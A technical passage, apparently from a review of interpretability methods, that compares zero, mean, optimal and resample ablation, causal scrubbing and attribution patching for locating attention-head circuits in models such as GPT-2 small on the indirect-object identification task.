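The first bracket is what varies from one IOI prompt to the next, such as which name is repeated. The second is what all IOI prompts share and ABC prompts lack, including that a name is repeated at all. Ablation with the IOI mean removes only the first bracket.

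Wang and colleagues also computed a separate mean for each template and each token position. They did so because the same position can have a different grammatical role in another template. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the tenth token is the second "John". In "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a drink to", it is the comma. An average over both sentences would mix what a head writes at a name with what it writes at a comma. Ablating with that average would remove grammatical information along with information about the names, and Wang and colleagues wanted to keep the grammar intact. (The number of prompts in the average also affects the score of the whole circuit.)

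A description of a mean ablation experiment is therefore incomplete without the reference distribution. The table shows what information from an IOI prompt three different means preserve, with zero ablation for comparison.

| Replacement | A name comes next | One name occurs twice | The answer is "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over IOI prompts | kept | kept | removed |
| Mean over ABC prompts | kept | removed | removed |
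| Mean over general web text | mostly removed | mostly removed | removed |
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |

The last two rows are nearly the same because few passages of web text call for a name at any given point, so the average over web text contains very little of that information. The web-text mean still keeps the head's typical output on ordinary text, including any constant that later layers rely on as a bias.

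The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment tests. Using zeros or a web-text mean removes the ablated heads' signal that a name should come next. A circuit can then complete the sentence only if it includes the heads that compute this signal, so these replacements suit the question of how the model comes to produce a name at all. A mean over matched task prompts preserves everything those prompts have in common, including the signal that a name should come next, so it suits the narrower question of how the model picks one name over the other.

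The metric also has to fit the question. A head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference, so researchers looking for the heads that make the model produce a name at all need probability or KL divergence instead.

Two experiments that use different replacements can therefore find different heads without either being wrong. In one small model compiled from a known program, even the correct circuit depends on the replacement. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because it compares heads across broad reasoning tasks that lack tightly matched prompts. For this reason, it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the head when nothing replaces its output, and it recommends mean ablation for controlled tasks such as IOI.

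Ordinary text is harder to handle than templates because it has no obvious equivalent of the ABC prompt. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama models classify the sentiment of sentences in Indonesian and four related languages that have little training data. They averaged each head's output over 75 Indonesian sentences, 25 each labelled positive, neutral and negative. If most of the sentences had been positive, the average would have been skewed the same way, and every ablation would have pushed the model towards answering "positive".

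### Values that the model never produces

Zero and the mean may both be vectors that the head never outputs. Head 9.9 outputs a vector for "Mary" on one prompt and one for "Alice" on another, and the mean over a hundred names is a weak mixture of all of them. A head also rarely outputs a vector near zero, because its attention weights sum to one and it can do so only by attending to positions whose vectors are very short. Later layers have not been trained on such inputs, so their response may be weak evidence of what the head normally does.

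Chan and colleagues made this objection in *Causal scrubbing* (2022), which presents a method for testing explanations of a model's behaviour. They argue that zero and mean ablation take the model off its usual distribution "in an unprincipled manner", and they prefer to replace a component's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show with a toy network how an unnatural value can mislead. The network reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes them through three units:

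u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. The natural inputs for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. Unit u₃ outputs 0 on all four inputs.

Grant and colleagues then add the difference between the two class averages to a class B input, which is a common way to test whether a direction in the model's internal space encodes a class. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its score rises to 0.5. The network now gives the answer for class A, which appears to confirm the hypothesis, but the whole score comes from u₃, a route the network never uses on natural inputs.

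Mean ablation can also remove information that is constant across the averaged inputs, as the same network shows. The average of the two class A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three units output 0 for it, so the network no longer recognises class A, even though both inputs belong to that class. This happens because u₁ and u₂ respond to a large value in one place, and averaging leaves half that value in each of two places. The usual rule that mean ablation preserves constant information holds exactly only if later components read that information linearly.

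Grant and colleagues measured three interventions in language models, none of them head ablation, and found that each moved the internal vectors away from their natural distribution. They stress that this need not invalidate a result. If an intervention adds a vector v and the next weight matrix W gives Wv = 0, the next layer receives the same input as it would have without the intervention. They recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves the vectors and repeat the intervention in different contexts, because a change that is harmless in one context can alter the output in another.

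*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* reports that setting the units selected for grammar to their means lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, while doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%. The second drop suggests how much general damage fixed values may do, though part of it may have occurred because some of the random units also carried grammatical information. A drop in the score is still weak evidence about a particular component unless ablating random components lowers it much less.

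### Optimal ablation

If the inserted value can itself do damage, one remedy is to look for the value that does least. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. Deletion is the loss of the information that the head carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which leads later layers to treat the prompt as a different one or puts them in a state that never arose in training. Only deletion is a measure of the head's importance. Their method replaces the head's output with the constant

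a* = argmin_a E_{x∼D} L( M(x, a), M(x) )

where M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the vector a in place of the head's, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. (The mean is a natural place to start: it would be the best constant if everything after the head were linear and L were squared error.)

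Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal it. The expected loss of a randomly drawn output is an average of the losses of its possible values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. All these replacements delete everything the head carried about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing.

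They tested the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The middle column of the table gives the loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under each of the other methods, for the median component. The last column compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from a matched replacement, which uses the component's output on the same sentence with unrelated names.

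| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with matched replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation and two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the inserted value rather than the lost information. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the matched replacement, which supports Wang and colleagues' complaint about it. The choice between the two means made little difference for most components, but it could still matter for the few heads that detect repetition.

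Optimal ablation's advantage also holds for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit Li and Janson found with optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best they found with mean ablation. They also searched for circuits that improved on the IOI circuit Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found circuit. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson infer from this that the older methods penalise a good circuit unfairly. Their argument assumes that the hand-found circuit is nearly right, which such tests are meant to establish.

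Optimal ablation removes the arbitrary choice of inserted value, but it still depends on the reference distribution. If researchers fit the constant on IOI prompts, it can contain anything those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts to remove this information. The constant may also be a vector that the head never produces. Gradient descent finds whatever value keeps the output closest to normal, even if that value works through a route like u₃ in the toy network.

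*MIB* includes optimal ablation among its methods for finding circuits, with two changes. It fits each constant to predict the correct text in the task data, whereas Li and Janson fit theirs to the model's own predictions. A constant in *MIB* could therefore get a low loss by making the model better at the task than it normally is. *MIB* also computes the constants once, before the search for a circuit begins. This takes much less computation, but Li and Janson note that the best constants depend on which other parts are ablated.

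### Mean ablation in recent work

Most researchers still use plain means. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most weights set to zero, so each part connects to only a few others. For each of 20 tasks in Python code, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task while every other part stayed fixed at its mean over the pretraining data. This mean corresponds to the web-text row in the table of replacements.

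Gao and colleagues took the mean over a broad reference distribution, the pretraining data, because they wanted complete circuits. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name but differ in the variable's type. Replacing activations with those from the other prompt in the pair preserves the name, so a circuit can pass the test without the parts that copy the name to the end of the text. A mean over the pretraining data removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, they found that patching within pairs gave good scores more easily but produced unsatisfying circuits.

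They also respond to the objections raised in *Causal scrubbing*. They argue that an unnatural mean matters only if the circuit depends on the parts they froze. Even then, it should hurt performance much more often than help, so the error would usually make a circuit look worse than it is. They accept that mean ablation is a weaker test than inserting randomly drawn values. In early experiments, it was much harder for their circuits to pass the test with random values.

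That reply is sound for the test they ran, which kept the circuit and ablated everything else. It doesn't apply when researchers ablate a single head to see whether the model needs it. In that case, the extra damage from an unnatural value makes the head look more important than it is, which biases the test towards including it in the circuit.

Nur'aini and colleagues showed that fixed values can also make the wrong heads look important in a test like that of Gao and colleagues. They scored every head by how strongly it pushed the model towards the correct label, and built a circuit from high-scoring heads. For comparison, they chose an equal number of heads with scores near zero. They tested each group in two ways: by ablating all other heads, and by ablating only that group. The table gives averages over the five languages for Llama-3.2-3B, with about 52 of its 672 heads in each group.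 It shows the share of the full model's accuracy that remained when a group was kept, and the share that was lost when the group was removed.

| Heads | Kept, mean ablation | Kept, zero ablation | Removed, mean ablation | Removed, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 90.9% | 64.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| Near-zero scores | 62.1% | 69.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |

Under mean ablation, the circuit did better in both tests. Under zero ablation, the near-zero heads retained more accuracy than the circuit when kept, even though removing them had little effect on the model. For Buginese, they retained 93% and the circuit 59%. The absolute figures can mislead, because a model that guesses among three labels will often be right, and random heads from outside the circuit also retained 52% on average. But guessing doesn't explain why the near-zero heads retained more accuracy than the circuit.

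Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that the model has redundant heads, or that zeroing the rest removed heads that had been interfering. They regard the removal test as the more informative of the two under zero ablation. The kept heads also received a residual stream missing the average output of more than 600 others, which is far from anything that occurred in training. Heads that perform well under those conditions may not be the ones that perform the task in a normal run.

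Nur'aini and colleagues call zero ablation harsher than mean ablation, which fits their results when they kept the circuit and ablated the rest. But when they removed the circuit's heads, accuracy fell about half as much with zero ablation as with mean ablation. So a test that uses zero ablation is not necessarily stricter than one that uses mean ablation.

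## Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt: resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the vector that the same head produced, at the same token position, when the model ran on another prompt x′:

a(x) → a(x′)

Unlike zero or a mean, a(x′) is always a vector that the head produces on an actual prompt. Researchers either choose x′ to be a corrupted prompt that differs from the clean one in one chosen detail, or draw it at random from a reference distribution. In both cases, the two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that a given position plays the same role in each.

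Many researchers call the technique activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda also use that name for the opposite experiment, putting a clean output into a corrupted run.

### What the swap isolates

The replacement changes the residual stream by a(x′) − a(x). If the head writes the same vector on both prompts, this difference is zero and the replacement has no effect, even if the model's performance depends on the head. The experiment can therefore detect only heads whose output depends on something that differs between the two prompts.

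A model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its heads will carry several kinds of information about the prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe how the choice of the other prompt determines which kind the experiment locates. Taking the replacement output from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of fact. Taking it from "Il Colosseo è dentro" keeps the landmark but changes the language. A third experiment takes the output from a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's country and puts it into one that asks for its city, which changes the fact the model has to recall. Replacing the output of a head that carries only the landmark's identity should have an effect in the first experiment but not in the third.

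An IOI prompt triggers many computations besides the choice between two names. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* lists some that GPT-2 small is likely to perform, such as recognising English text, tracking how common each name is, and working out that the next word should be a name. Most of these run the same way whichever name occurs twice, so swapping a head's output between two IOI prompts leaves them intact. Like a mean over matched prompts, such a swap can show how the model picks Mary over John, but not how it recognises that a name should come next.

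Some of the model's preferences still affect the score. In Nanda's example, a constant bias raises John's logit relative to Mary's by about 1, out of a total logit difference of 3. The bias cancels if each prompt in a pair serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one.

The position where the two prompts first differ also matters. GPT-2 computes each position from that position and earlier ones, so if the prompts first differ at S2, every head output before S2 is the same in both, and swapping it changes nothing. The previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 act at the token after S1, which comes before S2. An experiment that corrupts only S2 will therefore measure exactly zero effect for them there, even though they belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found.

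### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the main choices for the IOI task. Their clean sentence is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", so the names appear in the order John, Mary, John.

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | What the swap traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one or both names, keeping the pattern | John, Alice, John; Alice, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names |
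| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| Break the pattern | John, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Mary, John | What is specific to the IOI task, such as the fact that a name occurs twice |
| Replace all the names with unrelated ones | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

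A duplicate-token head such as 3.0 signals that a name is a repeat and where it first appeared. The effect of replacing its output depends heavily on the row. If the researcher exchanges the two names throughout, the third name still repeats the first, so the signal should stay the same and the head may seem irrelevant. If the third name becomes Alice, there is no repeat to signal, so replacing the head's output removes the information.

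The table doesn't include a change that moves the indirect object but keeps her name the same. Nanda suggests swapping the first two names and leaving the rest of the sentence alone (Mary, John, John). The answer is "Mary" in both prompts, so a head that carries only her name should write much the same vector in each, while a head that carries a pointer to her position should write different ones.

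Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with narrow changes to the prompt, which help identify what each head tracks. They recommend confirming a finished circuit with a wide set of prompts that varies everything the circuit is supposed to process, because with a narrow change, parts outside the circuit would still supply whatever the two prompts share.

Swapping activations between even a well-chosen pair of prompts shows where information is, but not what the model computes from it. Nanda took two prompts that differed only in S2 and swapped the whole residual stream at one position and layer at a time. In the early layers, only swaps at S2 had an effect. During layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the effect moved to END. This fits the account in which those heads carry a signal about the repeated name. But Nanda points out that the result would be the same if the heads copied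 the name "John" itself to END and later heads output any earlier name that differed from it.

### Resampling compared with the mean

A small example shows when resample ablation and mean ablation agree. Suppose a head outputs h = +1 on half the prompts in the reference distribution and −1 on the other half. Take a prompt where it outputs +1, and let the score be either h, which is linear in the head's output, or h².

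| Replacement | Inserted value | Score if the next step is linear | Score if the next step squares its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output from a random prompt | +1 or −1 | 1 or −1, on average 0 | 1 |
| Output from the opposite prompt | −1 | −1 | 1 |

When the next step is linear, resampling has the same average effect as mean ablation, because averaging a linear function's outputs gives the same result as applying the function to the average input. Single draws still differ (here the loss is either 0 or 2), so researchers have to average over many draws.

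When the next step squares its input, mean ablation removes the whole score and resampling removes none of it. Both results are correct. Mean ablation shows that the next step needs an input of size 1, and resampling shows that the head gives the next step no information about which prompt is being run, because the squared value is 1 on every prompt.

*Causal scrubbing* argues for resampling by distinguishing two claims about a head's output. The first is that the model doesn't use the output at all. Researchers could test this by replacing the output with enormous numbers, but that would ruin almost any model. The second, more useful claim is that the output carries no information relevant to the task, even though later layers may depend on its usual range of values. Random resampling preserves that range and breaks only the link between the output and the current prompt.

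In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test in which GPT-2 small's IOI circuit runs with all heads outside it ablated. The circuit recovered less of the full model's logit difference under resample ablation, which took the other heads' outputs from single ABC prompts, than under mean ablation, which used averages over 100 ABC prompts. If everything downstream were linear, the two methods would have given the same average score, so the gap reflects non-linear steps such as attention and layer norm. The difference was statistically significant when they replaced whole head outputs, but not when they replaced individual edges.

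The metric alone can make resample ablation appear more damaging than mean ablation. KL divergence is a convex function of the logits, so variation in the logits raises its average. Even if a head's output affected the logits linearly, resampling would on average give at least as large a divergence as using the mean. This may partly explain why, in Li and Janson's comparison, outputs from random IOI prompts did more damage to the median component than the IOI mean did.

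Swapping in the head's output from a prompt with the opposite answer lowers the score in the linear column from 1 to −1. This loss of 2 is twice the average loss under the other two replacements, because the swap inserts the wrong answer as well as removing the right one. A fixed cut-off in logits will therefore include more heads in the circuit when the corrupted prompt has the opposite answer.

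Resampling also does not guarantee that the model as a whole stays in a normal state. After an opposite-prompt swap, head 9.9 may write "John" at END while the other name movers write "Mary". Each head produces its vector on some prompt, but there may be no ordinary prompt that produces them together. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that such swaps tend to move the model less far from its usual distribution than zero or mean ablation does.

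### Token replacement and Gaussian noise

Some researchers corrupt the prompt without writing a second one. In their 2022 work on factual recall, Meng and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, the vectors that enter the first layer. This method doesn't require a matching landmark or name, but it gives the model inputs that correspond to no token, so the head outputs in the corrupted run may be abnormal.

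In the IOI experiment described earlier, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. They then restored one head's clean output at a time. For a given metric, they always detected different sets of heads under the two corruptions. With probability as the metric, they detected the following numbers of heads.

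| Class | Detected with token replacement | Detected with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The noise experiments also gave head 0.10 the wrong sign. On a clean prompt, this head attends from S2 to S1 and helps to signal the repeated name. Under noise, it appeared to harm performance when measured by probability or KL divergence, and it had a weaker negative effect when measured by logit difference. With token replacement, no metric gave the wrong sign. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely destroyed the head's usual attention to S1. They suggest that a head in layer 0 is especially vulnerable because it reads the noisy embedding directly.

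They also found that noise disturbed the name movers. These heads' attention to IO averaged 0.58 on clean prompts but fell to 0.26 under noise, with another 0.21 going to S1. With token replacement, the heads kept their usual pattern with the two names' roles swapped, as they should when the other name becomes the right answer. The fall to 0.26 is not strong evidence of damage, because a name mover that had lost only the information about which name repeats might also divide its attention between the two names.

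In their next, more informative experiment, they restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. This should repair the behaviour if the noise has merely removed information. After token replacement, the logit difference recovered fully (a normalised effect of 1.04). After noise, it recovered only about halfway (0.49), and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. Zhang and Nanda tentatively infer that the noise sends other corrupted information to the name movers.

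Noise also changed the results for factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs after adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with token replacement. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, however, token replacement produced the sharper peak. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly, which leaves little for a patch to restore.

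Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever a suitable prompt exists, and adding noise only when researchers cannot find analogous words of the same length. Their evidence that noise damages the model's internal processing comes mainly from one task in one small model, but noise has no advantage on the IOI task that would offset this damage.

Which tokens researchers corrupt can matter even more than how they corrupt them. The experiments above corrupted S2 and missed most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S1 and IO instead, they found all three with nearly every combination of corruption method and metric.

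The likely reason is that each corruption removes different information. If only S2 changes, "Mary" is still in the sentence. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers to that name at once, while restoring one name mover adds only that head's contribution. If IO becomes "Alice", the S-inhibition heads can direct attention to the right position, but the name there is wrong. Recovering "Mary" then requires the clean outputs of the name movers, which carry that name. Researchers should therefore corrupt other tokens too before ruling out a head that shows little effect under one corruption.

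### When the replacement decides the circuit

Nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which method is wrong. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by using tiny transformers that a compiler builds directly from a program. One of them, X-Proportion, calculates at each position the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. It has two layers with one attention head each, and the program does not use the first head or the second MLP layer.

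An edge runs directly from the input to the second head. The input contains both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions from this edge. Resampling the edge from the same position in another text leaves the positional information unchanged, so resample ablation shows that the model can do without the edge. Zero ablation deletes that information, so the calculation fails and the edge has to be included in the circuit.

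This disagreement had affected an earlier evaluation. In 2023 Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated resampling. They compared the results with the edges that zero ablation requires, and none of the methods recovered the supposedly correct circuit in full. Miller and colleagues compared the results instead with the edges that resampling requires, and adapted two of the methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, both for X-Proportion and for a second compiled program, which reverses a sequence.

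Both versions of the circuit are right for their own question. If working out positions is part of the task, the edge belongs, and if positions are given, it does not. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2 small, where a previous-token head has to know which position comes just before its own. Parts that supply only this information may be necessary for the IOI task and still show no effect when researchers resample them from prompts of the same template. (A mean for each position would hide them too.)

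The choice does not always change the answer. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which a prompt gives examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 and the model should continue 3+3= with 7. Google's Gemma-2 9B got 86% of these problems right after 16 examples. Ye and colleagues traced the extra +1 to a circuit that includes six heads in the model's later layers, and replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a matching prompt of ordinary sums.

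The model went back to ordinary addition, giving the ordinary sum in 100% of cases and the off-by-one answer in 0%. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Ye and colleagues repeated the test with zeros and with means over 100 prompts of ordinary addition, and got the same percentages both times.

Several features of this experiment make the three methods more likely to agree. Early layers seem to compute the ordinary sum, and the six heads add a correction late in the model, so removing the correction leaves a complete answer. The means came from ordinary addition, so like the resampled outputs they carried no +1. Ye and colleagues also removed all six heads together and measured accuracy, which can hide large differences in logits once every answer has changed. The agreement is good evidence that the heads matter for the +1, but weaker evidence that the three methods would rank individual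 heads in the same order.

### Causal scrubbing

A single resample ablation tests the claim that one output carries no information the task needs. Causal scrubbing applies the same test to everything that a hypothesis about the model treats as irrelevant. Researchers first write the hypothesis as a small graph of simple steps and match each step to a part of the model. The hypothesis then permits two kinds of replacement:

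- If it gives a part no role, that part's output may come from any random prompt.
- If it gives a part a role, the output may come from any prompt on which that role has the same result.

*Causal scrubbing* illustrates the second kind with a model that reads three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that part A only checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so if the hypothesis is right, replacing A's output on one with its output on the other should not change the model's behaviour.

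The algorithm starts from the model's output and works backwards. At each step it draws new random prompts and makes every replacement the hypothesis permits, so a single run may combine pieces from many prompts. The researchers then compare the average score with that of the intact model. A large drop means the model used information that the hypothesis left out.

The procedure tests whether inputs that should be interchangeable under the hypothesis are interchangeable for the model. It does not test how the model encodes the result of each step, and some incorrect hypotheses can still produce only a small drop.

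A researcher who had helped find the IOI circuit later applied causal scrubbing to it at Redwood Research. Paths outside the circuit received inputs from prompts with the same template but random names, while the MLP layers could still act on every path of the circuit. The logit difference fell to 1.85, about 50% of the full model's, compared with 87% in the original test, which used mean ablation. In a stricter version that preserved only the direct interactions between the circuit's heads, the logit difference fell to 0.83, or 22%.

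Two differences from the original test probably account for much of the drop. First, resampling seems to do more damage here than mean ablation, as Miller and colleagues also found. Second, causal scrubbing restricts paths, whereas the original test restricted only heads. With mean ablation, for example, the name movers at END could still read the correct output of the induction heads at S2 directly, a connection that the proposed circuit does not rely on and that causal scrubbing removes.

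These were informal experiments on 100 samples, and the results varied widely. In the first, the standard deviation of 2.13 was larger than the mean, so if the values were roughly normal, the scrubbed model gave the wrong name a higher logit on about one prompt in five. Still, 100 samples are enough to distinguish an average of 50% from one of 87%. The circuit captures an important part of how GPT-2 small does the task, but many other paths contribute, and the mean-ablation score made the explanation look more complete than it was.

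### Attribution patching

Resample ablation takes one run of the model for each replacement. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes a manageable 144 runs, but testing every edge takes 32,491. In GPT-2 XL, testing all 1,200 heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all of these effects from one run on each of the two prompts and one backward pass, which computes gradients. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation in the GPT-2 XL example by a factor of about 30,000.

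For a corrupted output in a clean run, the estimate is

change in LD ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∇_a LD

where ∇_a LD is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output, taken on the clean run. The gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes as each number in the output changes. Multiplying it by the size of the replacement extends that rate of change in a straight line. Nanda's original version goes in the other direction, with the gradient from the corrupted run and the difference clean minus corrupted.

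A straight line is a good approximation when the change is small compared with the rest of the residual stream. On the IOI task, Nanda found that the estimates were close to the real effects for head outputs, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, that layer's output seems to function as an extension of the token embeddings.

The method can miss a head completely if its effect has saturated. Suppose that a head writes an amount h, and that the next step passes on h only up to a limit of 2.5:

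LD = min(h, 2.5)

On the clean prompt h is 5, and on the corrupted prompt it is 0. Resample ablation lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 0. But at h = 5 a small change in h doesn't affect the logit difference, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching estimates no effect. If the gradient is taken on the corrupted prompt instead, the slope is 1 and the estimated effect is 5, twice the true size.

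Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed much of this problem with an existing technique called integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean ends instead of using just one. In the example, the slopes at h = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, which multiplied by the change of −5 gives an estimate of −2, close to the true −2.5. More points would bring the estimate closer.

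In a real model, Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients. The averaging also makes KL divergence usable. That metric is at its minimum of zero when the model runs unaltered on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and the simple method would score every edge at zero. (The blended embeddings correspond to no real token, so this repair reintroduces some of the unnaturalness of Gaussian noise.)

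They used the scores to build circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small, and measured how much of the full model's score each circuit retained. Integrated gradients did at least as well as the simple method on every task. The difference was largest for subject-verb agreement, where the simple method's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. The simple method had scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and the model needs that edge for the task. Some of the method's smaller circuits had no working connection from input to output.

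The fix was not enough on the IOI task. Circuits found by actually resampling each edge quickly reached more than 80% of the logit difference, while those found by either gradient method levelled off at about 60%. Hanna and colleagues saw this gap with the logit difference but not with KL divergence.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to find candidate heads, then testing the highest-scoring ones by actually replacing their outputs. The replacements show which heads attribution patching overestimated, but they can't reveal the importance of a saturated head that scored near zero, because that head is never tested.

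## Breaking a behaviour versus restoring it, and total versus direct effects

A swap between two prompts can run in either direction. In noising, researchers run the clean prompt and insert a component's output from the corrupted prompt, to see whether the behaviour breaks. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert the clean output, to see whether the behaviour returns. For a component M, the two effects on the logit difference are

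N = LD(clean) − LD(clean, with M corrupted)

D = LD(corrupted, with M clean) − LD(corrupted)

If every component only added its own contribution to the logit difference, N and D would be equal, but in a real model they can differ greatly.

### Necessary to maintain, sufficient to restore

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component's clean output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether that output is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. A necessary head is not sufficient if the behaviour also needs other heads, and a sufficient head is not necessary if another head can do the same job.

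A component is necessary or sufficient only relative to the chosen prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John", the model still predicts that a name should come next. A head that restores the right answer in that run is therefore sufficient only when the rest of the model already predicts a name.

Necessity depends on the prompts in the same way. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it completes with another number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced the output of head 5.6 with the output it produces for a noisy version of the first number, the share fell to 82.5%. When they used its output from a prompt with a different number instead, the share was 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. The researchers suggest that these heads help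 the model recognise that the token is a number, which would make them necessary in the first experiment and irrelevant in the second.

Researchers often go from "patching these components changes the behaviour" to "these components are the mechanism". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object to this step in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The second claim requires that the components be necessary and that no other mechanism could produce the behaviour. They recommend testing in both directions, but only as a partial remedy. In their view, a claim of necessity is about whether the output on a particular prompt would have changed, and it has to specify what else stays fixed.

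That requirement is easier to meet when studying neural networks than in most sciences, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one component's output replaced and choose what to hold fixed. Ruling out other mechanisms is much harder, since it may require ablating many combinations of components.

### AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the two directions with three components, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. Suppose A and B are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows the effect of patching one component at a time.

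| Component patched | C = A AND B, noising | C = A AND B, denoising | C = A OR B, noising | C = A OR B, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | breaks | no effect | no effect | restores |
| B | breaks | no effect | no effect | restores |
| C | breaks | restores | breaks | restores |

With the AND gate, noising identifies all three components, while denoising identifies only C, because restoring A alone leaves B corrupted. With the OR gate, denoising identifies all three, while noising identifies only C, because corrupting A alone leaves B clean. In a transformer, heads that depend on one another in series can act like an AND gate, and backup heads are a real example of an OR gate.

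Arithmetic inside a model can produce both AND and OR patterns. When A and B are each 0 or 1, max(0, A + B − 1) computes AND and min(1, A + B) computes OR. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third type, the ADDER gate, where C = A + B. Each input contributes to C independently of the other, so breaking the behaviour and restoring it both identify the gate.

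Chen and colleagues tested this scheme on the IOI task. They searched for one circuit in GPT-2 small by noising and another by denoising. They classed edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They then removed either one or two edges that fed the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage.

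The OR result partly follows from how the edges are classified, because an edge with a large effect when removed alone would probably have been in the noising circuit. The AND result is better evidence because it doesn't follow from the classification. The classes also depend on how many edges each search keeps. If one circuit is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges will be misclassified as AND or OR edges, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits about the same size. In the circuits they mapped, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

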